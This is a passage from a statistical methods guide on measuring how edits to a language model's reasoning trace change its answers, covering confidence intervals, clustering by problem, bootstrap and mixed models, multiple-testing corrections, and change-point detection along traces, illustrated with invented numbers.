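Arawjo's only direct criticism of Bowyer and colleagues is that their Bayesian interval for paired differences deteriorates beyond about 125 observations. Arawjo prefers an older formula, the Bonett–Price interval. Below that size, worst-case coverage was slightly lower for the Bayesian interval (89.0%) than for Bonett–Price (91.7%). Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate.

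### What a yes-or-no verdict costs

Some studies turn each set of continuations into a single verdict. Von Recum and colleagues, for example, required at least five correct out of eight. A problem that the model solves 70% of the time fails this rule in about 19% of unedited batches, so two unedited batches from the same prefix get different verdicts 31% of the time.

| True chance of a correct answer | Chance of failing "5 of 8 correct" |
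|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 70% | 19% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 50% | 64% |

An edit that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 80% raises the failure rate by five points, while one that lowers it from 70% to 60% raises the failure rate by 21 points. Both edits lower the chance of a correct answer by ten points, so a comparison of verdicts partly measures how close each problem was to the threshold before the edit.

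The pass/fail verdict also leaves out the large uncertainty in a result from eight continuations. Five correct out of eight passes and four fails, although the two results differ by only one answer. With five correct, the Wilson interval for the chance of a correct answer runs from 31% to 86%.

Calling a difference significant when p < 0.05 also reduces the result to a yes or no. If the deletion had flipped 32 answers instead of 34, the excess would have been 12 points instead of 14, and p would have been 0.053, which is not significant by that rule. Reporting the interval avoids giving those two flips so much weight.

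A study that needs to classify results can account for uncertainty in its classification rule. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) drew 50 continuations at each step of a model's reasoning. In one analysis, they labelled a step "high" only if the lower Wilson limit for the rate of reaching the reference answer was above 50%. This requires at least 32 of the 50 continuations to reach that answer, or seven if only eight are drawn. A step that misses the threshold doesn't necessarily have a true rate below 50%, so interpreting the misses requires a third label for undecided cases.

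Du and colleagues used Beta distributions to decide whether a step was consequential. They required a 95% probability that the step had changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten percentage points. They applied this test to stretches of neighbouring steps, which gave them more data than a single position provides. The deleted checking script would not pass, because the probability that its effect exceeds ten points is only about 73%.

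## Combining results across problems

The checking-script experiment so far covers one trace on one problem. To find out whether deleting a check matters more generally, suppose the experimenter collects 40 problems, each with one trace that contains a checking script. On each problem she samples ten continuations with the script in place and ten after deleting it. Of the 400 unedited continuations, 20% flip, and of the 400 edited ones, 26% do. The excess flip rate is 6 points. (As before, the numbers are invented.)

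If all these continuations were independent, the standard error of the excess would be √(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.26 × 0.74/400), or 3.0 points, and the excess would be 2.0 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.04). But groups of continuations share a problem, and allowing for this raises the standard error to 3.4 points and p to about 0.09.

### Why 400 continuations are not 400 observations

Continuations from the same problem resemble each other. On some problems nearly every continuation reaches the recorded answer, and on others half of them flip. If nine continuations from a problem have flipped, the tenth probably will too, so it adds little information. In the extreme case, where every problem either always flips or never does, ten continuations give no more information than one, and the 400 continuations in each arm are equivalent to 40 independent observations.

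The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as a share of the total variance:

ρ = variance between problems / (variance between problems + variance within problems).

The design effect is the factor by which the grouping inflates the variance of an average. With K continuations per problem it is

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ.

Anglin traces the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that the average group size is a reasonable substitute for K when the groups differ in size.

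Suppose that in the example the flip rates vary between problems with a variance of 0.056, and that the average variance within a problem is 0.12. Then ρ is 0.32 and the design effect is 3.9, so the 400 continuations in one arm are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. The standard error of the 20% no-edit rate is 3.9 points, about twice the 2.0 points from the simple formula. Sampling more from each problem has a limited benefit, because K continuations are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ, or about three per problem here.

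The correlation ρ depends heavily on how the experimenter chose the problems. If flip rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ρ is 0.33. Keeping only the problems with rates between 25% and 75% lowers it to 0.08.

Repeated answers to the same problem can be highly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so the ten together carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gave each model 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0. The repeats were nearly identical, so treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

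These figures apply to a single average. An answer-flip study estimates the difference between two arms on the same problems, and the subtraction cancels much of the variation between problems. The relevant correlation is therefore the share of the variance of the paired differences that lies between problems, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses. It is usually smaller than the correlation for a single average, and calculating it requires splitting the variance of the paired differences into between-problem and within-problem parts.

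### Two sources of variance

For each problem, subtract the unedited flip rate from the edited one. These differences vary between problems for two reasons. The true effect of the edit may be large on one problem and absent on another. Write τ for the standard deviation of the true effects. The measured effect on each problem also contains sampling noise, because each arm has only K continuations. If w is the average variance within a problem, meaning the average of p(1 − p), each arm contributes w/K. Averaging over N problems gives

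variance of the mean effect = (τ² + 2w/K)/N.

If τ in the example is 0.15, or 15 points, then with N = 40, K = 10 and w = 0.12, the variance is (0.0225 + 0.024)/40, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The mean effect of 6 points is about 1.8 standard errors from zero.

As K grows without limit, the second term disappears, leaving only the first, and the standard error falls to 0.15/√40, or 2.4 points. Only adding more problems can lower it further, so an experimenter with a fixed budget has to trade the number of problems against the number of continuations per problem.

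For the differences, ρ is τ²/(τ² + 2w), or 0.09, and the design effect is 1.8, much less than the 3.9 for a single arm. It is smaller because problems that flip easily with the script tend to flip easily without it. In this example, the flip rates in the two arms have a correlation of 0.8. With a different set of 40 problems in each arm, the standard error would have been 5.8 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this approach for language-model benchmarks. He compares two models on the same questions, but the formulas also apply to one model with and without an edit. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. If each question was sampled several times, the analyst should first average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the answers would violate the assumption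 of independent draws.

The same problem arises when a benchmark asks several questions about one text. Miller recomputed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10%.

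Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise, but Miller advises against it because it can turn variance within questions into variance between them, which resampling can't reduce. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Wang found the same shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

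Wang also measured the two parts by comparing pairs of models on the same questions. With one answer per question, sampling noise was usually the larger part. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. The invented example has a similar balance, since τ is about a third of √(2w). It is less certain that edits to reasoning behave the same way, because all of Wang's data are correctness scores, and an edit that matters only on a few problems would have a larger τ for the same average effect.

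### These problems, or problems like them

The experimenter can make two claims, which need different standard errors. The first is that deleting the check raised the average flip rate on these 40 problems. A repeat of the experiment would use the same problems, so the standard error includes only sampling noise. The second is that deleting checks raises the average flip rate on problems of this kind. A repeat would use new problems, so the standard error must also include variation between problems.

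| Calculation | Standard error | Excess ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All draws pooled as independent | 3.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 to 11.8 points |
| These 40 problems only: √(2w/(KN)) | 2.4 points | 2.4 | 1.2 to 10.8 points |
| Problems of this kind: √((τ² + 2w/K)/N) | 3.4 points | 1.8 | −0.9 to 12.9 points |

So the data support the claim about these problems but leave the general claim open. (The 2.4 points in the second row match the earlier figure for unlimited continuations only because 2w/K happens to be close to τ² here.)

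The pooled standard error is wrong for both claims. It is too large for the claim about these problems because it includes differences in how easily each problem's answer flips with no edit, which cancel when both arms use the same problems. It is too small for the general claim because it divides the variation between problems by 400 when there are only 40 problems. The two errors partly offset each other in this example, but they don't always. With 100 continuations per arm on each problem, the pooled standard error would be 0.9 points, while the correct one for the general claim would be 2.5. The evidence for the same 6-point effect would then look overwhelming (z = 6.4) when it was actually modest (t = 2.4).

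Wang argues that a confidence interval can reflect sampling noise alone only when the specific questions tested are the ones of interest, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an attempt on famous open problems. He criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks for software agents, for basing its intervals on sampling noise alone. A company that wants to remove checks from an agent that runs the same 40 jobs every night could reasonably use this narrower interval, but a researcher who writes that "models rely on their checks" could not, because that claim extends beyond the problems tested.

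The claim about fixed problems can still be more informative. Suppose the deletion raises the flip rate by 90 points on two of the 40 problems and does nothing on the other 38. The check clearly mattered on those two problems, but even with unlimited continuations, the average effect of 4.5 points would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero by the general formula. The within-case permutation test that Yang and colleagues ran can detect this kind of effect. A significant result shows that the edit changed answers in at least one of those cases, but doesn't show how often it would in others.

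The general claim also depends on where the problems came from. Miller calls his population of questions hypothetical, and few benchmarks are random samples from any population. If the experimenter kept only problems with mixed answers, or only traces in which the model checked its work in writing, the claim applies only to problems that would pass the same filter.

### Four ways to get the interval

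#### Per-problem differences

The simplest method for the general claim is a t-test on one number per problem:

1. On each problem, subtract the unedited flip rate from the edited flip rate.
2. Take the mean of the 40 differences and their standard deviation, *s*.
3. Divide *s* by √40 to get the standard error.
4. Extend the interval 2.02 standard errors on either side of the mean. The 2.02 comes from the t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom and replaces the usual 1.96.

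The experimenter doesn't need to know τ or w, because the measured differences already contain both kinds of variation. In the example, *s* would be about 22 points. That is more than the 15-point spread of the true effects, since it includes sampling noise. To estimate τ itself, she subtracts that noise:

estimate of τ² = *s*² − 2ŵ/K,

where ŵ is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over the problems and both arms. The result can come out negative when τ is small, which means that the data show no clear variation in the effect. Wang tested a correction of this kind on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of the variance between questions had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

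#### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error adds up the errors within each problem before squaring them. For a single flip rate p̂ from *n* continuations in total, the formula is

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over problems of [Σ over that problem's continuations of (*y* − p̂)]²),

where *y* is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. If continuations of a problem tend to flip together, their deviations from p̂ have the same sign and add up. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

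To compare the arms, the experimenter regresses *y* on whether the continuation was edited and clusters the standard errors by problem. When every problem has the same number of continuations in each arm, this gives almost the same result as the t-test. The regression is more useful when she wants to adjust for another variable, such as how late in the trace the edit came.

The t-test and the regression can estimate different averages if problems have different numbers of continuations. The t-test gives each problem the same weight, while the regression gives more weight to problems with more continuations. If long problems lose continuations to the token limit, they count for less in the regression. The researcher should decide beforehand which average to estimate.

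#### Resampling whole problems

A cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by building many imitation datasets from the real one:

1. Draw 40 problems at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn problem, keep all its edited and unedited continuations together.
3. Recompute the excess flip rate.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

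When Iwase and colleagues modelled how often regenerated answers matched the originals, they drew a sample of problems and kept every regeneration of each one. Chandrahas's library evalci includes a function for this method.

Also resampling the continuations inside each drawn problem would count the sampling noise twice, because the problem's flip rates already include it. In the example, this would raise the standard error from 3.4 to about 4.1 points. Resampling continuations while keeping all 40 problems fixed estimates the error only for the claim about these problems.

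Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Wang shows that with enough questions it agrees with the direct formula. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no simple formula. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, used it for an experiment much like an answer-flip study. They took a model's reasoning on a question, added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and let the model continue. They recorded whether it answered by itself or called a tool. The sentence expressing doubt led to more tool calls than the confident one in all 18 combinations of nine open models and two sets of questions, by a median of 20.6 points.

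Saxena and Upadhyay also estimated what share of the changed decisions were sensible, such as calling a tool on a question that the model had failed without one. The denominator of this share, the number of changed decisions, is random, so they recomputed the whole ratio in each of 20,000 resamples of the questions. For one model, only 15 decisions changed across 953 questions, and five of them were sensible. The interval for the share ran from 7% to 64%, so even 953 questions gave almost no information about it.

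They state that their intervals cover variation between questions but not between random seeds or software setups. This matters because most of their runs used temperature 0. For one Gemma model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two steps to answer, the gap between doubt and confidence was 66.5 points (interval 63.5 to 69.5). When they sampled 100 questions three times each at temperature 1, keeping the three runs of each question together in the bootstrap, the gap was 43.0 points (interval 36.2 to 49.8). The direction was the same, but no one could have predicted the change in size from the first interval.

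#### A mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects model describes the individual flips and estimates the variation between problems at the same time. For problem *i*,

log-odds of a flip = α + *u*ᵢ + (β + *v*ᵢ) × edited,

where "edited" is 1 after the edit and 0 otherwise. The term *u*ᵢ lets problems differ in how easily they flip, and *v*ᵢ lets the effect of the edit differ between them. The model treats both as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates their spread.

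Many analyses include only the random intercept *u*ᵢ, which assumes that the edit shifts the log-odds equally on every problem. If the shift varies, the standard error of β is too small for a claim about problems in general, much as it is when the variance formula omits τ.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests whether models that read images and text give in to user pressure, reusing the same items under five kinds of pressure. It fits a random intercept for each item, and differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variance on the log-odds scale, which is too much to ignore. It also reports bootstrap intervals from resampling items, which don't rely on the random-intercept model's assumptions.

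These statistical models can fail when the answers to most problems never change. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), language models rated the tone of each headline before and after a confirmation. Many of them kept most ratings the same, and the estimated variation between headlines became extreme, while the odds ratios became inflated and unstable. The paper instead reports population averages with a cluster bootstrap, and does not interpret an estimate when ratings changed for fewer than ten headlines. An answer-flip study on easy problems could run into the same difficulty. *EduPluginBench* (2026) names a fallback in advance, a logistic regression that estimates the average effect and adjusts its standard errors for clustering.

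The coefficient β describes the change on a given problem, not the change in the overall flip rate. Suppose half the problems flip 10% of the time and half flip 90% of the time, and an edit doubles the odds of a flip on each. The rates become 18% and 95%, and the average rises from 50% to 56%. The odds ratio is 2 on every problem but only 1.3 for the averages. The experimenter can avoid confusing the two by using the fitted model to predict the overall flip rates with and without the edit, and reporting the difference in percentage points.

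The t-test is enough for a study with equal numbers of continuations and one edit per problem, and it is the easiest method to check. A mixed model is worthwhile when the experimenter wants to study several factors at once or estimate how much the effect varies.

### When there are few problems

All four methods estimate the variation between problems from the problems in the study. With 40 differences, the estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about 11%. With five, it is off by about 35%, so the t-test uses a wider interval, extending 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 2.02.

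The bootstrap does not correct for having few problems. For roughly bell-shaped differences, its interval is about 4% narrower than the t-interval with 40 problems, 18% narrower with ten and 37% narrower with five. With three problems, the interval runs from the smallest measured effect to the largest. This is because one resample in 27 consists of three copies of the problem with the smallest effect, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same holds for the largest. All three measured effects fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so for symmetric effects this nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

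Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. Neither ordinary nor cluster-robust intervals based on the central limit theorem had the right coverage in small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. This is a reasonable choice, but with five problems the data contain little information about τ, so its prior will largely determine the width of the interval. A study that uses such a model should also show the result under a second prior.

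Another option is the sign-flip test, which evalci carries out exactly for up to 12 items. If the edit has no effect, the difference between the two arms on each problem is equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The test therefore computes the average difference under every possible combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed average. With five problems there are 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Reaching significance at the 5% level requires at least six problems, however many continuations the experimenter draws.

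### Several traces or positions in one problem

Studies often take several traces from each problem, or edit each trace at several positions. Each of these adds a level of grouping. With M traces per problem, and K continuations per arm from each,

variance of the mean effect = (τ² + υ²/M + 2w/(MK))/N,

where τ² now covers only the variation between problems and υ² the variation between traces of the same problem. Suppose that the earlier variance of 0.0225 consists of 0.015 between problems and 0.0075 between traces. Adding a second trace to each of the 40 problems lowers the standard error from 3.4 to 2.8 points. An analyst who treats the 80 traces as independent would report 2.4.

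The remedy is to group results by problem, the highest level. The experimenter averages all the differences within a problem into one number before the t-test, or keeps all of a problem's traces and positions together in the bootstrap. Neither method requires an estimate of how strongly the results within a problem are correlated. Both also account for the correlation between edits that are compared with the same unedited continuations. If she tests three edits at one position against the same ten unedited continuations, an unusually low count of flips in those ten makes all three edits look stronger.

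Clustering by problem can change the strength of a result considerably. In Matteson's pooled data of 636 token positions from 40 problems, the statistic for the effect of re-feeding fell from 8.6 to 5.5 when he clustered by problem. Bogdan and colleagues analysed traces from only ten problems, and that small number of problems limits any general claim.

Problems sometimes fall into larger groups, which makes the group the highest level of clustering. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40. Correcting for this clustering raised the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points. When each rule counted as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

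*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) has a similar structure in part of its data, where 24 puzzles are relabelled versions of three. The paper treats each of these puzzles as its own group, because three groups would be too few for a bootstrap, and states that the resulting intervals do not generalise to other types of puzzle. The 40 problems in the checking-script study should be examined for the same kind of repetition. If they are ten templates with different numbers filled in, N is closer to ten than to 40.

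Grouping by problem also does not determine how much weight each position gets. If the experimenter edits every sentence and pools the results, a problem whose trace has 300 sentences counts ten times as much as one with 30. Averaging within problems first gives both the same weight, but it reduces each trace to a single number and so hides which positions mattered.

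## Testing many edited positions

Deleting the checking script tests one step of one trace. To find out which steps matter, an experimenter will repeat the test along the whole trace, and each repetition can produce a false positive. The traces of Bogdan and colleagues average 144 sentences. If no sentence in such a trace affects the answer, testing each one at the 5% level still gives about seven significant results (144 × 0.05). *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for prompt edits, where 60 tests would give three false findings.

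Suppose the script was one of 20 positions that the experimenter tested. Its p-value, rounded to 0.03 so far, is 0.026. If no position had any effect and the tests were independent, the smallest of the 20 p-values would be 0.026 or lower with probability

1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁰ = 41%.

The result is then weak evidence, because she picked the script after seeing that its result stood out. The evidence would be stronger if she had chosen the script before seeing any data and would have reported the result whatever it was.

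### Limiting the chance of any false finding

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 positions the threshold is 0.0025, and the script's p-value is ten times that. With 100 continuations per arm and a no-edit flip rate of 20%, an edit has to flip at least 33 answers to be significant in a single test, 40 if there are 20 tests, and 44 if there are 144.

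The Bonferroni correction needs no assumption about how the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Benditkis, Heesen and Janssen note in *The false discovery rate (FDR) of multiple tests* (2015) that the bound is sharp. Under some forms of dependence the error rate reaches 5%, so a looser threshold would not always keep it within that limit.

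Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It sorts the *m* p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The correction has to cover every comparison the experimenter made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas re-analysed a published ranking of nine language models on a large exam benchmark. Readers of such a ranking look at the eight gaps between adjacent models, but nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction over all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

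### Limiting the share of false findings

An experimenter who tests 144 sentences may be willing to accept a few false findings among many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings declared. For a rate of 5%:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th one with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
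3. Find the largest *i* whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Declare that position and every position with a smaller p-value.

The table shows the six smallest p-values for the 20 positions in the invented example. The other 14 are all above 0.08.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
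| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 (the script) | 0.0260 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Two positions are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but its position still counts as significant because the fifth-smallest p-value is below its threshold. The script fails under all three corrections.

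Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gives the Benjamini–Hochberg formula. The adjusted value for the *i*-th smallest p-value is the smallest (*m*/*j*) × p₍ⱼ₎ over all ranks *j* from *i* upwards, capped at 1. The script's adjusted value is 20/6 × 0.026, or 0.087, so it would be included in the list if the experimenter tolerated a false discovery rate of 10%. The adjusted value also depends on the other positions. If the script had the smallest p-value of the 20, its adjusted value could be as high as 0.52, even though its own data were the same.

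A false discovery rate of 5% means that the share of false findings on the list averages 5% over many repetitions of the study. In a single study, the list may contain no false findings or several. Correlation between the tests can make this share vary more from study to study, even when its average barely changes.

### Which tests to correct together

A family is a set of tests that share one correction. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests into families by the claim they support. Its main claims rest on 16 tests, of which seven were significant before correction and six after Holm's correction. It also warns that a result that is not significant after correction does not show that the effect is zero. Correction makes it more tempting to assume so, because many moderate results stop being significant. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*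 puts 252 comparisons between reasoning and direct answering into its main family and corrects the tests for its other questions separately.

An experimenter studying many traces can correct for multiple tests within each trace or across all of them. If she corrects within each of 100 traces at the 5% level, and no edit affects the answer in any of them, about five traces will still contain a false finding. She can accept this if she wants to describe one trace she picked in advance. If she wants to say how many traces contain a decisive step, she has to compare her count with the five expected by chance, or correct across all positions in all traces.

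### A permutation test on the largest effect

The permutation test for a single comparison extends to a whole set of positions, where it shows how large an effect chance produces somewhere among them. For edits that each have their own unedited arm:

1. At every position, shuffle the labels "edited" and "unedited".
2. At every position, compute the difference in flip rates and divide it by its standard error.
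3. Record only the largest of these values, ignoring sign.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

The adjusted p-value for a position is the share of shuffles whose largest value is at least as large as that position's real value. If we didn't divide by the standard error, the positions with flip rates near 50%, which are the noisiest, would set the threshold for all the others.

If the 20 tests are independent, the script's adjusted p-value is about 0.41, compared with 0.52 under Bonferroni. The difference can be larger when many positions have almost no flips in either arm, because those positions can't produce a large gap by chance. They hardly affect the largest gap in the shuffled data, but Bonferroni still counts each of them as a full test.

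The shuffles have to preserve any dependence between the tests. Suppose an experimenter edits 40 problems at the same five relative positions and compares averages over problems. In each shuffle, she reverses the signs of all five differences for a problem together, because a problem that is unusually unstable at one position is probably unstable at the others.

The test also needs enough shuffles. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The five significant gaps in Chandrahas's ranking all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, exactly 36 times this minimum, so the true values may be much smaller. For 144 positions, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.00035, and 2,000 shuffles per position cannot produce a p-value that small. The test on the largest effect avoids this problem because its p-values are already adjusted.

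### Neighbouring positions share continuations

An experimenter who resamples along a trace draws one set of continuations from each prefix and uses most sets in two comparisons. The set that starts just after step 10 serves as both the arm with step 10 and the arm without step 11. If 60 of 100 continuations in that set happen to reach the recorded answer when the true rate is 50%, the error raises the estimated effect of step 10 by ten points and lowers that of step 11 by the same amount.

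Write V₁₀, V₁₁ and V₁₂ for the shares reaching the recorded answer just before steps 10, 11 and 12. The estimated effects of steps 10 and 11 are

V₁₁ − V₁₀ and V₁₂ − V₁₁.

If no step affects the answer, all three shares have the same sampling variance, s². Each difference has variance 2s², and their covariance is −s² because V₁₁ appears in both with opposite signs. The correlation between neighbouring effects is therefore −0.5. Effects further apart have no continuations in common and are uncorrelated. Noise alone will therefore often produce a rise at one step that is reversed at the next.

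If several edits at one position share one unedited control arm of the same size as their own arms, the correlation between any two of their estimated effects is +0.5. Giving each edit its own control arm avoids this correlation.

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any of these patterns of dependence. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. For one-sided tests on approximately normal statistics, *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives the condition that no correlation is negative. Neighbouring steps of a trace violate this condition. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) cites classical examples in which negative correlation makes the procedure too lenient.

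The minus sign doesn't matter for two-sided tests, because reversing the sign of every second difference makes all the correlations positive and leaves every p-value unchanged. But positive correlation alone does not guarantee that the procedure controls the false discovery rate for two-sided tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample to statisticians' long-held belief that it does so under any correlation. (GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof and Dobriban checked it.) In the example, the false discovery rate is above 1.04% at a nominal 1%. The excess is tiny, and the example requires a common factor that moves all the real effects against all the null ones, unlike a trace where only neighbours are correlated.

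Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, study a case closer to a trace, in which correlations of either sign fade with the distance between tests. They prove that the false discovery rate then stays below the nominal level times a factor that doesn't grow with the number of tests. But the factor is large, about 15 at the 5% level with no real effects and correlations much weaker than 0.5. An older bound, which holds under any dependence, has the factor 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* for *m* tests. This is only 5.6 for 144 positions, so the newer bound helps only with far more tests than a trace provides.

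Dividing the nominal level by the older factor restores the guarantee under any dependence. With 144 positions, Benjamini–Hochberg would then run at 0.9% instead of 5%. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes this fix as very conservative. In the table of 20 positions, it would leave one finding, fewer than Bonferroni leaves.

In a trace, the odd-numbered steps share no continuations with each other, and neither do the even-numbered ones, so the experimenter can run Benjamini–Hochberg at 2.5% on each set and combine the two lists of findings. The proportion of false findings in the combined list is at most the sum of the proportions in the two lists, so its expected value is at most 5%.

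Running the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on all the steps would probably do little harm either. *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that, in large samples, the procedure still controls the false discovery rate when every pair of groups is compared, even if a difference reported in the wrong direction counts as a false discovery. Those tests also share data and fail the positive-dependence condition.

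### Why the largest effects are exaggerated

Even when an effect passes a correction for multiple testing, its measured size may be too large, because the position with the largest measured effect tends to be one where noise raised the measurement. If the true flip rate is 20% everywhere, so that no edit has a real effect, and each arm has 100 continuations, the largest of 20 measured increases averages about 11 percentage points. The largest of 144 averages about 15 points, which is more than the 14 measured for the script.

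Real effects also look larger than they are. Suppose an edit truly raises the flip rate from 20% to 30%. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 positions, the measured gap must be at least about 20 points, which happens roughly 6% of the time. When the edit passes, its measured effect averages about 22 points, more than twice the true effect. A stricter correction therefore reduces false findings but makes the effects that pass more exaggerated.

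The experimenter can avoid selection bias by choosing positions on one set of continuations and estimating their effects on another. The second set's noise did not influence the choice, so the choice does not bias the estimates. She can split her existing continuations in half, or use all of them to choose positions and then draw fresh ones at only those positions.

In the example, 20 positions with 100 continuations in each arm require 4,000 continuations. Six of the positions have p-values below 0.05. The experimenter draws 400 fresh continuations per arm at these six, which adds 4,800. At the script, suppose 80 of the 400 new unedited answers flip (20%) and 116 of the 400 edited ones do (29%). The effect shrinks from 14 points to 9, with an interval from 3 to 15, but the p-value is 0.003. With six tests in this round, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083, so the effect at the script is significant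 after correction. Drawing 400 per arm at all 20 positions would have required 16,000 continuations.

Fresh draws also show whether the list of positions is stable. Matteson found that it often was not, even between identical runs. Fresh draws can't show whether the same kind of step matters in other problems. If an experimenter notices that checking steps have the largest effects in a set of 40 problems, she needs new problems to test the claim that checks matter more than other steps.

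### Looking for jumps along the trace

Testing each step by itself ignores the order of the steps. Du and colleagues used that order to get much more information from the same samples. In one geometry problem they describe, the model twice suspects an error, in almost the same words. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. A judge reading the text can't easily tell these two steps apart, so Du and colleagues needed a reliable measurement for individual steps.

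Three small Qwen models each wrote ten solutions per problem for 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with their long "thinking" mode switched off. The smallest model also ran with thinking on for three of the benchmarks. A value curve plots the share of the 50 continuations at each step that reached the recorded answer. A step is consequential if it moves this curve by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

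Consequential steps are rare. They made up 1.8% of all steps in one set of solutions by the smallest model without thinking. At that rate, 1,000 steps would include 18 consequential ones, and testing every step at the 5% level would flag about 49 of the other 982 even if none of those had any effect.

#### How the method works

Du and colleagues assume that the value curve consists of flat stretches separated by jumps. A computer search then looks for the best places to cut it. Take a stretch of steps with *N* continuations in total, of which *K* reached the recorded answer, and write p̂ = *K*/*N*. Its cost is

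−[*K* ln p̂ + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − p̂)],

which is low when one rate describes the whole stretch well. Every cut lowers the total cost at least slightly, so each one also carries a fixed penalty, and the search minimises the sum of costs and penalties.

Suppose ten steps have a rate of 50% and the next ten have 60%, with 50 continuations per step. Fitting one rate to all 20 steps gives a negative log-likelihood of 688.1, and fitting two rates gives 683.1. The reduction of 5.1 is smaller than the penalty of 6 used in most cases, so the search does not split the steps. With 25 steps on each side, the reduction is 12.6 and the search finds the jump. The search gains power by pooling continuations across steps. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 continuations, while a comparison of two single prefixes has only 50 on each side and would need about 392 on each side to detect a ten-point jump reliably.

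To set the penalty, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 flat curves for each model and benchmark, with realistic lengths and a range of true rates. They chose the smallest penalty at which no more than 2% of the flat curves had any cuts. Long traces have more places for a false cut, so they needed higher penalties. This calibration replaces the correction for multiple tests.

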